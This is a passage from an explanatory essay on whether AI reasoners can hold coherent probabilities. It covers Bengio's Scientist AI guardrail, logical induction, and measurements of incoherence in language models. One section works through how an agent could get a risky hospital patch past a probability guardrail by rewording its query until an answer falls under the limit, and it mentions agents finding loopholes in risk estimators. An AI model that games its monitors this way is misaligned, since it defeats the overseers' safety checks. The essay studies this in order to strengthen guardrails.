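The proof doesn't require the Predictor to be coherent or close to the posterior. The hard part is showing that R_shell and C_bad are small. Bengio and colleagues consider a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users before serious harm occurred. If 1% of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, one in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

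In practice the errors would surely be related. A Predictor that overlooks one form of manipulation will tend to overlook it with every user. An appendix to the paper gives a formula that shows how much this matters. It treats a Predictor's errors as a direction in a space with d dimensions, m of which are relevant to harm. For a random direction, the average share of squared error in the harmful dimensions is m/d. The probability that the share reaches some larger value v is at most

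exp(−(d/2) × [v ln(v/(m/d)) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − m/d))]).

With d = 10,000, m = 100 and danger starting at v = 2%, the limit is about three in a billion. But if the errors move together in groups of a hundred, so that d is effectively 100 and m is 1, the limit rises to 82%. Coherence won't necessarily help, because a coherent Predictor that is wrong about one mechanism will be wrong about many questions that depend on it. Bengio and colleagues recognize that dangerous Predictors may be less rare if harmful errors align with errors that training barely penalizes.

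They expect C_bad to be small because consequence-invariant training does not directly favour dangerous Predictors. Any increase would have to come from an accidental link between danger and something training responds to. Researchers could test the claim that R_shell is small by looking for dangerous Predictors with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim, though failing to find them wouldn't prove it.

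### Which claims need the exact posterior?

Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. With enough training, the Predictor approaches the exact posterior, so it becomes safe if the exact posterior is safe. The different claims therefore depend on accuracy to different degrees:

| Claim | Must the Predictor be close to the exact posterior? | Main further assumption |
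|---|---|---|
| It is safe in the limit of unlimited training | Yes | The exact posterior is safe behind its own guardrail |
| It applies a risk limit correctly | Yes, within a known margin | The query is one that the margin covers |
| Its training is consequence-invariant | No | No reward for the effects of its answers |
| It is unlikely to be dangerous | No | R_shell and C_bad are small |

The assumption that the exact posterior is safe behind its own guardrail isn't trivial, because many individually acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable risk. For example, if 500 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the increases added up, they would take a 0.1% risk to about 13%.

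Realizability also has a different role here. Bengio and colleagues assume that at least one correct causal model is available, and argue that this is plausible because their models can be computer programs of any length. If the assumption fails, the bound on dangerous Predictors still holds, but a Predictor's safety is judged by a posterior that may not reflect the hazard. Bengio and colleagues treat whether the posterior is adequate as a separate question, which their theorems don't settle.

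The argument for rarity also applies only to harms that need many coordinated mistakes or very large ones. The paper excludes honest, uncoordinated errors caused by too little data or computing power. An ordinary inconsistency in the Predictor's credences could produce such an error.

### A verdict that depends on how the question is split

Bengio and colleagues say that the Predictor will never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution. They don't show how this could affect a single decision, but a simplified example can. Suppose a guardrail blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of harm, instead of comparing the action's risk with that of staying silent. An AI agent proposes installing a software patch on a hospital's servers. When queried directly for the probability of harm, the Predictor outputs 0.9%, so the guardrail allows the patch.

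Now suppose the Explainer asks whether the patch conflicts with the backup system. The Predictor gives this a probability of 2%, with a 50% chance of harm if there is a conflict and 0.2% if there isn't. By the law of total probability, the risk is

0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.002 = 0.01196,

or about 1.2%, so the guardrail blocks the patch. The two answers differ by only 0.3 percentage points, but the second is a third higher than the first. In log-odds the gap is about 0.29.

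The verdict therefore depends on whether the guardrail splits the question into cases, and a different split might give another answer. Bengio and colleagues use the same symbol, Q(y | x), for a direct answer and for an average over the Explainer's cases. That is harmless if both equal the exact posterior, but here the two answers differ, so at least one must be wrong by about 0.15 percentage points or more. The average isn't necessarily more accurate, because the Predictor may have misjudged the chance of a conflict.

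An agent that can choose how the question is worded could exploit this. Suppose the exact posterior risk is 1.2%, and each wording adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.29 in log-odds. A single wording then gets the patch approved about 27% of the time. If the agent can try ten wordings and keep the most favourable answer, it succeeds about 95% of the time. The harm-bound paper raises the similar question of how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

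The Latent Coherence measurements of language models exclude rare events, so they don't show how large such gaps are near a 1% limit.

### Can margins and abstention absorb the error?

Bengio and colleagues anticipate the objection that exact Bayesian inference is intractable. They reply that approximation errors don't give the Predictor an incentive to steer the world, because training still doesn't reward it for doing so. They say their claims about accuracy hold only with enough data and computing power. They add that the Explainer reduces the error, and that the guardrail can leave a margin for the remaining error and should abstain when the uncertainty is large.

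With a margin of ε, the guardrail approves only actions whose estimated risk is below the limit minus ε. If the Predictor is never more than ε away from the exact posterior, the risk of those actions is also below the limit according to the posterior. With a 1% limit and an ε of 0.3 percentage points, the guardrail would refuse anything above 0.7%, including the patch. But with an ε of one percentage point, which would be excellent accuracy for most forecasts, it could never approve anything. For a catastrophe with a limit of one in a million, ε would have to be smaller than that.

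A margin in log-odds would be more practical. If the Predictor's error in log-odds never exceeded 0.29, the guardrail could lower its limit from 1% to about 0.75%, or from one in a million to about 0.75 in a million, and still approve many actions. The paper's guardrail measures risk in log-odds, but its main accuracy assumption measures error in ordinary probability. A Predictor that satisfies this assumption can be very accurate overall and still be wrong about small risks by a factor of ten.

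The paper also defines epistemic caution, which deals better with small risks. A Predictor is epistemically cautious if it is rarely much more confident than the exact posterior. With a threshold of 1%, the Predictor fails on a query if it answers below 0.5% when the posterior is above 1%. The patch doesn't count as a failure, because the Predictor's answer of 0.9% isn't below 0.5%. Designers could use this property by setting the guardrail's limit at 0.5%, so that the guardrail would rarely approve an action with a posterior risk above 1%.

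However, "rarely" refers to the queries that normally come up in use, and an agent searching for approval may produce unusual ones. Nobody yet knows how large the margin should be, since the paper leaves measuring the error from limited computation to future work. It suggests, among other options, training an estimator of this error and adjusting the guardrail's threshold accordingly. Another approach is to train for consistency directly, which researchers have tried with other systems.

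Bengio and colleagues also hope that inconsistency will expose deception. A major worry about any honest predictor is that its answers might not reflect what it has learned, a problem known as eliciting latent knowledge. They argue that if the Explainer gives a plausible but false rationale for a conclusion, the probabilities in the rationale will be inconsistent, and training will penalize this. They accept that this is only a partial solution. The method also works less well if honest answers are often inconsistent, because inconsistency is then weaker evidence of deception.

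### Outside criticism

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about an earlier version of the proposal, argues that a system can't learn what causes what without either acting or making causal assumptions. This matters for a guardrail because it has to predict what an action will cause. For example, servers with a certain patch might fail more often because the patch is faulty, or because engineers install it on servers that are already failing. More records of which servers were patched and which failed won't necessarily be enough to tell which explanation is right.

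A commenter replied that some causal assumptions are easy to obtain, such as that causes generally precede effects and that people usually use causal language correctly. The essayist answered that the result would be a system for indexing human knowledge, not a scientist. The 2026 paper does make causal assumptions, including that causes can't come later than their effects and that the same mechanisms operate in the past and the future. It also lets the surrounding software gather new information. This seems an adequate reply to the claim that causal learning is impossible, but it requires the prior to be correct about more things.

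According to the essay, the approach could also be dangerous even if it succeeded. If someone asked how to cure cancer, an honest answer might include building an AI agent to do it. A guardrail could withhold that answer, but only if it recognized the danger. In an April 2026 interview, Bengio told Robert Wiblin that the guarantee covers harm an AI does of its own accord because of implicit or uncontrolled goals, but not harm done by people who misuse it.

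Bengio plans to use the Predictor first as a guardrail for existing AI agents, and later to build an agent from it. He told 80,000 Hours that the main change is to train toward the Bayesian posterior over questions in natural language. Wiblin reports that critics doubt the method would be that technically solid in practice, and think it may arrive too late to matter. LawZero, which Bengio founded to develop the method, had raised about $35 million, and he estimated that a frontier-scale model would cost billions.

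*AI Safety* (2026) recommends using Scientist AI as one component of a larger system, alongside independent verification and operational controls. In the hospital example, an independent check with a different model or a test on a spare server could catch the risky patch. Asking the same Predictor again in the same words would only give 0.9% again.

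## Can any real reasoner be fully coherent?

No real reasoner can be fully coherent, because coherence requires certainty about every mathematical truth and no algorithm can provide that. Real reasoners probably can't perform exact conditionalization either, even for questions unrelated to mathematics. Researchers have therefore looked for a weaker standard that a computable reasoner can meet. The best-known one, logical induction, recovers much of what the safety proofs use, but only in the long run, and an AI may make a catastrophic decision before then.

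### Logical omniscience

Coherence requires certainty about every theorem, which philosophers call logical omniscience. Anyone who is unsure of a sum she hasn't done yet is therefore incoherent.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) considers the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A coherent agent never gives a statement less credence than another statement that implies it, so it must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the agent must give it a credence of 0.

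Someone who hasn't computed the digit would sensibly give each of the ten possibilities a credence of 1/10. These credences sum to 1, but they are still badly incoherent. By Andrews and Sarkar's measure, they are 0.9 away from the nearest coherent credences, which assign 1 to the true digit. A person who picks a digit at random and gives it a credence of 1 is 0 away if she is right and 1 away if she is wrong, so she also averages 0.9. Squared error does distinguish the sensible reasoner from the reckless one, with a penalty of 0.9 for the first and an average of 1.8 for the second.

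I. J. Good, who later proved the theorem about free information, had noticed the problem by 1950. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage complained that a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π must compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Ian Hacking replied that the difficulty is general. He proposed that a person's credences have to respect an implication only once she knows about it. That seems a reasonable excuse for ignorance, but it leaves open what her credences should be before she finds the proof, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out.

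The Dutch book argument is much weaker here. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) credits the philosopher Ellery Eells with observing that a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the agent doesn't to guarantee a profit. A bookmaker who has computed the digit can buy a $1 bet on it from the agent for 10 cents. The agent will certainly lose 90 cents, but it is hard to call the agent irrational for not having computed the digit.

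More computing power doesn't solve the problem. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) notes that no computable credences can be coherent about arithmetic. To see why, suppose a program could calculate a coherent credence in any arithmetical statement to within one third. Its answer would be above one half for every provable statement and below one half for every disprovable one. Logicians have shown that no program can always separate the two. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, makes the more general point that computable beliefs about logic always leave something out.

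This affects safety because many questions about an AI system's actions are partly mathematical. Suppose the file assistant has the full text of a script and an exact list of the files it will run on. Whether the script deletes the user's photographs is then a fact about a computation, like a digit of π. A coherent assistant would already know the answer, but a real one has to run the script, analyse it or guess.

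### Why exact conditionalization is out of reach

Conditionalization is hard even for a finite list of yes-or-no questions. A Bayesian network compactly describes a joint distribution in which each variable's probability depends on only a few others. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating probabilities in these networks is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for it, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, would give polynomial-time methods for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists doubt that such methods exist, but the question, known as P versus NP, is still open.

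Suppose a server has n on-off settings and a long list of rules, each requiring at least one of three settings to be in a given position. Deciding whether any configuration satisfies all the rules is a standard hard problem called 3-SAT. Now build a Bayesian network in which a fair coin decides each setting and a final variable records whether all the rules hold. The probability that they hold is the number of valid configurations divided by 2ⁿ, so deciding whether that probability is above zero is as hard as solving 3-SAT.

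Approximation can be just as hard. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that estimating conditional probabilities in these networks is NP-hard, even if the estimate may be off by slightly less than one half. Suppose the server has an extra switch, which is on with probability 0.99. A technician reports that either the switch is on and all the rules hold, or the switch and every other setting are off. Given this report, the probability that the switch is on is 0 if no configuration satisfies the rules, and at least 0.99 if one does. An estimate within 0.49 of the true probability would therefore reveal whether the rules can be satisfied. Simulating the server many times won't help much, because the report may be so improbable that the simulation almost never produces it.

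With continuous variables, a conditional probability may not be computable. Nathanael Ackerman, Cameron Freer and Daniel Roy constructed a pair of quantities that a computer can sample together, although no algorithm can compute the distribution of one given the other. They also showed that this distribution becomes computable if the measurements contain suitably smooth random noise.

These are worst-case results. Exact updating is fast in networks shaped like trees, and it was feasible in the exploding-bandit experiments because there were only 1,024 hypotheses. But a safety proof that assumes conditionalization for every possible prior and observation probably assumes an AI that can't be built.

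### The Benford test and inductive coherence

One early response was to require coherence only in the limit of unlimited thinking time. In 2012, the computer scientist Abram Demski described an algorithm whose credences approach a coherent distribution as it runs. But this requirement is weak, because a program could meet it by giving a statement an arbitrary credence until it finds a proof, then switching to 1. Its credences about what a script does could therefore be arbitrary until it runs the script.

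*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) proposes a test of the probabilities a program assigns to statements when it doesn't have time to work out whether they are true. The test uses the numbers 3↑ⁿ3. The first is 3³ = 27, the second is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, and the third is a tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below. Nobody is ever likely to learn the first digit of the third number. But all of these numbers are powers of 3, and about 30.1% of the powers of 3 (exactly log₁₀(2) in the limit) begin with a 1. A program passes the test if the probability it assigns to 3↑ⁿ3 beginning with a 1 approaches log₁₀(2) as n grows.

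A programmer could cheat on this test by writing 0.301 into the code, so there is also a general version, which covers every sequence of statements whose truth values no sufficiently fast program can tell apart from tosses of a biased coin. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that passes. To assess a statement, it searches for a simple category that contains the statement and in which the proportion of true statements stays stable however other simple criteria divide the category. They left open whether any algorithm could both pass the test and become coherent in the limit.

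*Inductive Coherence* is about relations between statements. Suppose a fast program produces an endless list of groups of three statements, and exactly one statement in each group is provably true. After n rounds of thinking, the sum of an inductively coherent reasoner's credences in the nth group must approach 1 as n grows. The reasoner must also meet two simpler conditions, on contradictions and on chains of statements that each imply the next. It follows that if a fast program lists only theorems, the reasoner's credence in the nth theorem after n rounds approaches 1 as n grows, even if the proofs grow too quickly for it to find them in time.

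### The logical induction criterion

Logical induction brings these ideas together by treating credences as prices in a market. The criterion works as follows:

1. On each day n, the reasoner gives every statement a price between $0 and $1, which is its credence. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise.
2. A theorem prover slowly publishes what it has proved. Each new theorem rules out some ways of labelling all the statements true or false.
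3. Traders buy and sell shares at the reasoner's prices. Each trader is a program that must choose its trades for day n in time polynomial in n.
4. A trader has bounded risk if its cash and shares never fall below some fixed level, such as a loss of $100, under any labelling that the prover hasn't yet ruled out.
5. A trader exploits the reasoner if its risk is bounded but the most it might have gained grows without limit. If no polynomial-time trader can do this, the reasoner is a logical inductor.

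If the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, a trader can buy one share a day. Once the prover publishes the theorem, each new share brings a certain profit of 50 cents, so the trader's winnings grow forever and the reasoner isn't a logical inductor. But a reasoner that makes this mistake for a week and then corrects it loses only a few dollars. The logical induction criterion allows this because it forbids only unlimited losses to fast traders, whereas de Finetti's criterion forbids any sure loss to any bookmaker.

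Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm that meets the criterion. It lists all the polynomial-time traders, gives each a limited budget, and combines their trades into those of a single firm. On day n, it searches for prices at which the firm can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, so the firm never gains more than $1 in total. If any one trader could make unlimited profits, the firm could too, so no trader can.

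Suitable prices always exist because each trader's orders must change continuously with the price. Otherwise, no price would work for a statement like "this statement's price today is below 50 cents", because traders would buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other. With continuous orders, the price settles extremely close to 50 cents.

### What follows from the criterion

Several useful properties follow, each because a reasoner without it would lose money forever:

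- **Coherence in the limit.** Every price converges, because a trader could otherwise keep buying low and selling high. The limiting prices obey the probability axioms.
- **Learning patterns before proving them.** A logical inductor has the property of *Inductive Coherence* and a version of the one that the Benford test measures. If some very distant digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, its credence that each is a 7 approaches 10%.
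- **Calibration.** If it keeps giving credences near 80% to statements from a quickly generated list, and the proportion of these that are true settles down, about 80% of them are true. (The proportion might never settle. If a single digit of π decides the truth of a billion statements together, then 50% can be the right credence in each while the record looks terrible.)
- **Trust in later beliefs.** Its credence today approaches the credence it expects to have on a given later day. This is an approximate martingale property, and it covers beliefs that change through thinking as well as through evidence.

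### What does not follow

The logical induction criterion doesn't guarantee coherence on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one even if its credences are changed on finitely many days. Someone could set every credence to 0 on day 23 and the reasoner would still qualify. They also give an example in which, on day 17, the reasoner has credence 0.12 in "A and B" but only 0.01 in B. The usual formula would then make the probability of A given B equal to 12, so they cap conditional probabilities at 1.

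The criterion also doesn't specify how long good behaviour will take. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate, for every theorem, a day after which a logical inductor will always be at least, for example, 99% sure of it. If a program could do this for every level of confidence, it could also decide whether any given statement is provable, which no program can do. It would search for a proof while checking whether the inductor's confidence was ever below one of those levels after the day calculated for it. One search would always succeed, because a logical inductor's credence in an unprovable statement stays below some limit short of 1.

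Their construction implies a bound on each trader's gains, but the bound can be so large that it gives little protection. The combined firm gains at most $1, and it gives the kth trader with a budget of b dollars a weight of 2^−(k+b). The proof implies that this trader can gain up to about 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the hundredth trader with a budget of $1, that is more than 10³⁰ dollars. Since a trader gains at most a dollar per share, the reasoner could make the mistake that this trader exploits an enormous number of times before the bound rules it out.

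Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors aren't meant for practical use. They compare them to Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable ideal of prediction that has still inspired practical methods. Research since 2016 has not removed these limits. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a task. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) objects that the theory doesn't extend easily beyond formal logic, and proposes a different betting market. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents logical induction as one answer to logical uncertainty, and suggests that an agent could use it to estimate whether another agent will cooperate while it is still searching for a proof.

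A logical inductor also doesn't choose actions or decide which questions deserve more thought. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, develop a related theory of choice for agents facing a long series of decisions. Their agents consider every efficiently computable hypothesis about how to get high rewards, test each one infinitely often, and follow those that deliver the rewards they predict. This is a sensible way to learn from mistakes, but it would be dangerous for an agent whose mistakes could be irreversible.

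### Do guarantees for coherent agents carry over?

Garrabrant and colleagues expect logical inductors to be a drop-in replacement for perfect Bayesians in theoretical models. In a safety proof, the substitution works only if the proof's conclusion is about the long run. The table compares three steps that these proofs rely on.

| Step in the proof | Coherent agent that conditionalizes | Logical inductor |
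|---|---|---|
| Splitting an expected value into cases | Exact every time | Error approaches zero over a quickly generated series of decisions |
| Expecting no change in one's own credence | Exact every time | Error approaches zero in the same way |
| Keeping some credence in the true theory | Probably stays above a known level forever | Positive in the limit, but can be zero on any given day |

The off-switch game shows how the long-run version works. In the hotel example, Rob defers as long as he overestimates the value of booking by less than 50q², where q is his credence that the booking is a mistake. Suppose Rob makes a long series of bookings and overestimates the value of the nth by 1/n. If q is always 10%, the limit is 0.5, so he defers from the third booking on. But if he grows more confident and q falls as 1/n, the limit is only 50/n², and he stops deferring at the fiftieth booking.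 His credences keep becoming more coherent, but the limit shrinks faster than his overestimate does.

A similar argument offers some protection against an agent that searches for a favourable wording. If the agent uses a fixed, fast method to produce ten equivalent wordings of each question, the differences between a logical inductor's answers approach zero. The agent may still gain a lot while the differences are still large, and the theorem doesn't cover an agent whose method is too slow for any polynomial-time trader to copy.

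The logical induction criterion does not protect against error on a single high-stakes question. Suppose a guardrail based on a logical inductor has to decide on day 23 whether a patch will wipe a hospital's records. The patch will wipe them, but the guardrail gives this a credence of 0.1% and approves the patch. A trader with $1 could have bought 1,000 shares in the true statement and made $999. The criterion rules out only unlimited profits, so it allows this mistake. The guardrail will correct its credence later, after the records are gone. The Bayesian harm bound does cover such a decision, with its stated probability, but it assumes exact conditionalization and realizability.

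One reply is that no question is really isolated. The patch belongs to a long list of possible patches, and a logical inductor that had learned to judge that list would probably judge this one well. But the criterion gives no way to calculate when it will have finished learning. Designers would have to find out by testing the system on similar patches whose effects they already know, and the results would be evidence about that system, not a theorem about logical inductors. Some newer proposals, such as prover-estimator debate, avoid the problem by not assuming coherent beliefs.

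## How coherent are the probabilities language models state?

The most coherent language models give answers to related questions that are usually consistent to within a percentage point or two. Other widely used models are off by much more, and no model in the studies below was fully coherent. The wording of a question also makes a large difference. Nearly all the evidence comes from short questions about events that are neither very likely nor very unlikely, so it is of little use for judging how coherent models are about the tiny probabilities a safety guardrail would have to estimate.

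### Early tests

Researchers first measured calibration. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested models with up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt listed the options by letter, the largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with size. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration noticeably worse. Models with further training on human feedback looked poorly calibrated, but adjusting the temperature, a single setting that controls how spread out a model's probabilities are, largely fixed this.

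In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked GPT-4 and three other models for probabilities involving 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather. They combined the answers into sums that would equal zero if the probabilities were coherent, such as P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B). Sums with more plus terms than minus terms were above zero for all four models, as they are for people.

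Zhu and Griffiths explain this with a theory of human judgement in which a person imagines a few cases, counts how often the event happens, and blends the result with a prior centred on 50%. With eight imagined cases and a weak prior, a person whose underlying credence is θ states 0.8θ + 0.1 on average. Underlying credences of 0.5 in A, 0.2 in "B and not A", and 0.7 in "A or B" are coherent, because the first two add up to the third. The stated credences will average 0.5, 0.26 and 0.66, so the first two will add up to 0.1 more than the third. A rival theory based on random noise fits the models' answers about equally well. The gap was closer to zero in the larger models, but none reached zero.

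*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applied ten checks of this kind to forecasts of real events. A check counted as failed if the inconsistency was at least as bad as giving a probability of 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. On questions from forecasting websites, o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed 58% of the negation checks and 47% of the checks based on the law of total probability.

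Their score is the profit that a bettor could guarantee in an imaginary market that penalizes errors near 0 and 1 more heavily. For example, credences of 0.5 and 0.6 in an event and its negation score 0.010, while credences of 0.89 and 0.01 score 0.057, even though both pairs miss a sum of 1 by 0.1.

Models that were more consistent also tended to forecast more accurately, though some checks tracked accuracy much more closely than others. For the rule that P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(A and B), the correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error was 0.92 on the website questions. For the law of total probability, it was 0.20 on those questions and −0.11 on questions drawn from news articles. So passing one check isn't much evidence that a model would pass the rest.

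### Betting against fifteen models

Andrews and Sarkar test everything that coherence implies for a fixed set of questions, rather than choosing particular identities. They gave each model a stock's previous 60 daily returns, without the company's name, and asked about the next day's return. The return could fall into one of four ranges, measured in standard deviations: below −1, between −1 and 0, between 0 and 1, or above 1. These ranges combine into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. They asked each question in a fresh session, as if it came from a different user. The experiment covered 15 models and 100 combinations of stock and date.

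They score incoherence by the profit that a bettor can guarantee per dollar staked, which they call the arbitrage profit. In one particularly incoherent set of answers, a model gave these probabilities:

- 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0
- 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1
- 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1

The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, but their probabilities sum to 0.7833, which is less than the wide range's probability. A bettor can exploit this with bets that each pay a third of a dollar if the return falls in the given range. He buys bets on the narrow ranges from the model for 13.33 and 12.78 cents, and sells it a bet on the wide range for 27.22 cents. If the return falls between −1 and 1, one of his bets pays the third of a dollar he owes the model. Otherwise, nobody owes anything. Either way he keeps 1.11 cents, or 0.0111 dollars. The distance to the nearest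 coherent credences is also 0.0111, because raising both narrow probabilities and lowering the wide one by that amount closes the gap.

The most coherent model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, allowed an average profit of 0.2 cents per dollar, and the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, allowed 19.9 cents. Newer models among the fifteen, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were less coherent than GPT-OSS-120B, so coherence doesn't simply improve with each generation.

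Accuracy varied far less, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216. More coherent models were generally more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy. Better models may be better at both, so this doesn't show that coherence makes a model accurate. Some of the newer models may also have been trained on data from the period, which would inflate their measured accuracy.

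In further experiments with GPT-OSS-120B alone, the model's answers became less coherent when the questions linked two stocks or several days. Adding questions can't lower the arbitrage profit, because a bettor with more bets to choose from can't do worse. Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared sets with equal numbers of questions. The more closely linked sets still allowed more profit, by about 0.1 cents per dollar for two stocks and 0.2 cents for two days. This matters for safety because a question about what an AI agent's plan will cause usually involves many linked events.

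Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. The answers became significantly less coherent when the user mentioned having had coffee that morning or having a phone battery at 70%. The most damaging remarks increased the profit about tenfold. In one of these, the user said their gut feeling was a probability of around 70%. Such a remark would make the answers incoherent if it pulled the probabilities for an event and its opposite towards the same number.

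Random variation explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions. When Andrews and Sarkar put all fourteen questions in one prompt, the profit fell to roughly what rounding would produce. The model can evidently answer these questions coherently, but it doesn't when they are in separate prompts.

### Direct answers and answers by cases

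The arguments for deference and for harm guardrails rely on splitting a belief into cases. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether seven frontier models obey the law of total probability when they have to work out the cases from evidence.

In one of his items, three news sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful or careless, and the prompt gives its track record. Potash asked for the probability that the plant will close, the probability that a source called the Vigoum Gazette is careful, and the probability of closure if it is careful and if it isn't. Each question went in a separate call, so that the model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. The correct answers satisfy

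0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

A model that gave the correct four numbers on the left but answered 0.35 when asked directly would have a gap of 4.3 percentage points, or about 0.20 in log-odds. Other items were about faults in a pump, or claims that linked several facts about invented people and companies. Some items gave every probability as a number, and others used only words such as "usually".

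A gap can mean that the model's judgements clash, or only that its answers vary with the wording. To separate these, Potash put some of the questions in three wordings. If the gaps are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, they average 0.3, and the clash persists. If they are −0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, they average 0, and the model is merely unstable. An average of three wordings still contains a third of the noise variance, so he subtracts that:

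persistent incoherence = √(mean of the squared average gaps − noise variance / 3).

The table gives the results in log-odds. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | Average gap | Rewording noise | Persistent incoherence | 95% interval for persistent part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.14 |
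| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.10 to 0.40 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.00 to 0.32 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.10 to 0.40 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.00 to 0.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.48 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Their median gaps were 0.3 and 0.5 points, so most answers agreed almost exactly and a few were well off. In the hotel example, a robot that was 90% sure of itself stopped deferring at a gap of just over one percentage point. These two models would stay within that limit on a typical item but exceed it on some.

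DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 had substantial persistent incoherence, between 0.27 and 0.35. DeepSeek was nearly exact on most items and far off on a few, and its figure is higher than its average gap because the persistent measure squares the gaps, which gives large ones more weight. GPT-6.1 Sol's persistent incoherence was small but also distinguishable from zero. The estimate for Opus is zero, but its interval is wide enough that Opus may be no more coherent than GPT-6.1 Sol.

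GLM and Gemini have the same average gap, but most of GLM's comes from instability, which averaging over several wordings should reduce. Gemini's gap would mostly remain after averaging, and a fixed correction wouldn't remove it either, because the persistent gaps were in different directions on different items.

All seven models did well on plain calculations. They did worst on chained claims with verbal evidence, where the average gap reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku, enough to turn 50% into 65% and 69% respectively. They mostly did well on causal questions, with two exceptions. DeepSeek and GLM each once gave the success rate that technicians had observed with a charging method, instead of the rate that imposing the method would cause. Both had given exact answers for every part of the correct calculation. Such an error could matter in a guardrail even if it is rare.

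In every model, direct answers with a gap above 0.5 were on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as those with a gap of 0.1 or less. This is partly because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. You can't tell from the gap which answer is wrong. On the incoherent items, Gemini's direct answers were less accurate than its answers by cases, while Haiku's and DeepSeek's were more accurate.

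Over all items, the answer by cases was closer to the truth only 39% to 49% of the time. That is discouraging for Scientist AI, which averages over cases partly to improve its answers, although none of these models had its special training. Longer reasoning didn't make answers more coherent. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used 16,900. When a rewording led a model to reason longer about the same question, its coherence didn't change.

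The study is small, with average gaps based on 90 items and persistent figures based on 57. That is enough to show that some frontier models are persistently incoherent, but not to rank them precisely.

### A statement and its negation

Some developers now sell models that return probabilities for other software to act on. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested one of these models, TypeSafe AI's Jev, on 160 items to which exactly one of three labels applied. In many items, a hypothesis either followed from a premise, contradicted it, or did neither. The researchers asked Jev separately whether each label applied and whether it did not.

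Jev's probabilities for the positive and negative phrasings of a question missed summing to 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times what its random variation could explain. Its probabilities for the three labels summed to 1.14. The errors were concentrated where Jev was unsure and averaged only 0.018 where it was most confident. Software that acts when a probability exceeds some threshold could therefore decide uncertain cases differently depending on whether its author phrased the question positively or negatively.

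Li and colleagues compared Jev with an ordinary language model, Qwen3.8-27B, whose probabilities they obtained in two ways. When they measured how likely the model was to produce "yes" as its next word, the sum for a statement and its negation missed 1 by 0.293, and the model rejected both in 196 of the 480 pairs. When they asked it to write down a probability, the sum missed 1 by 0.122. The average sum was too low with the first method (0.74) and too high with the second (1.05). Much of the incoherence therefore depends on how researchers obtain the probabilities.

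Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models for the probability that something would succeed, such as a student passing an exam, and separately for the probability that it would fail. Each model's two answers added up, on average, to between 92% and 117%, and the average exceeded 100% for 14 of the 16 models. When a scenario stated the probability, every model repeated it correctly.

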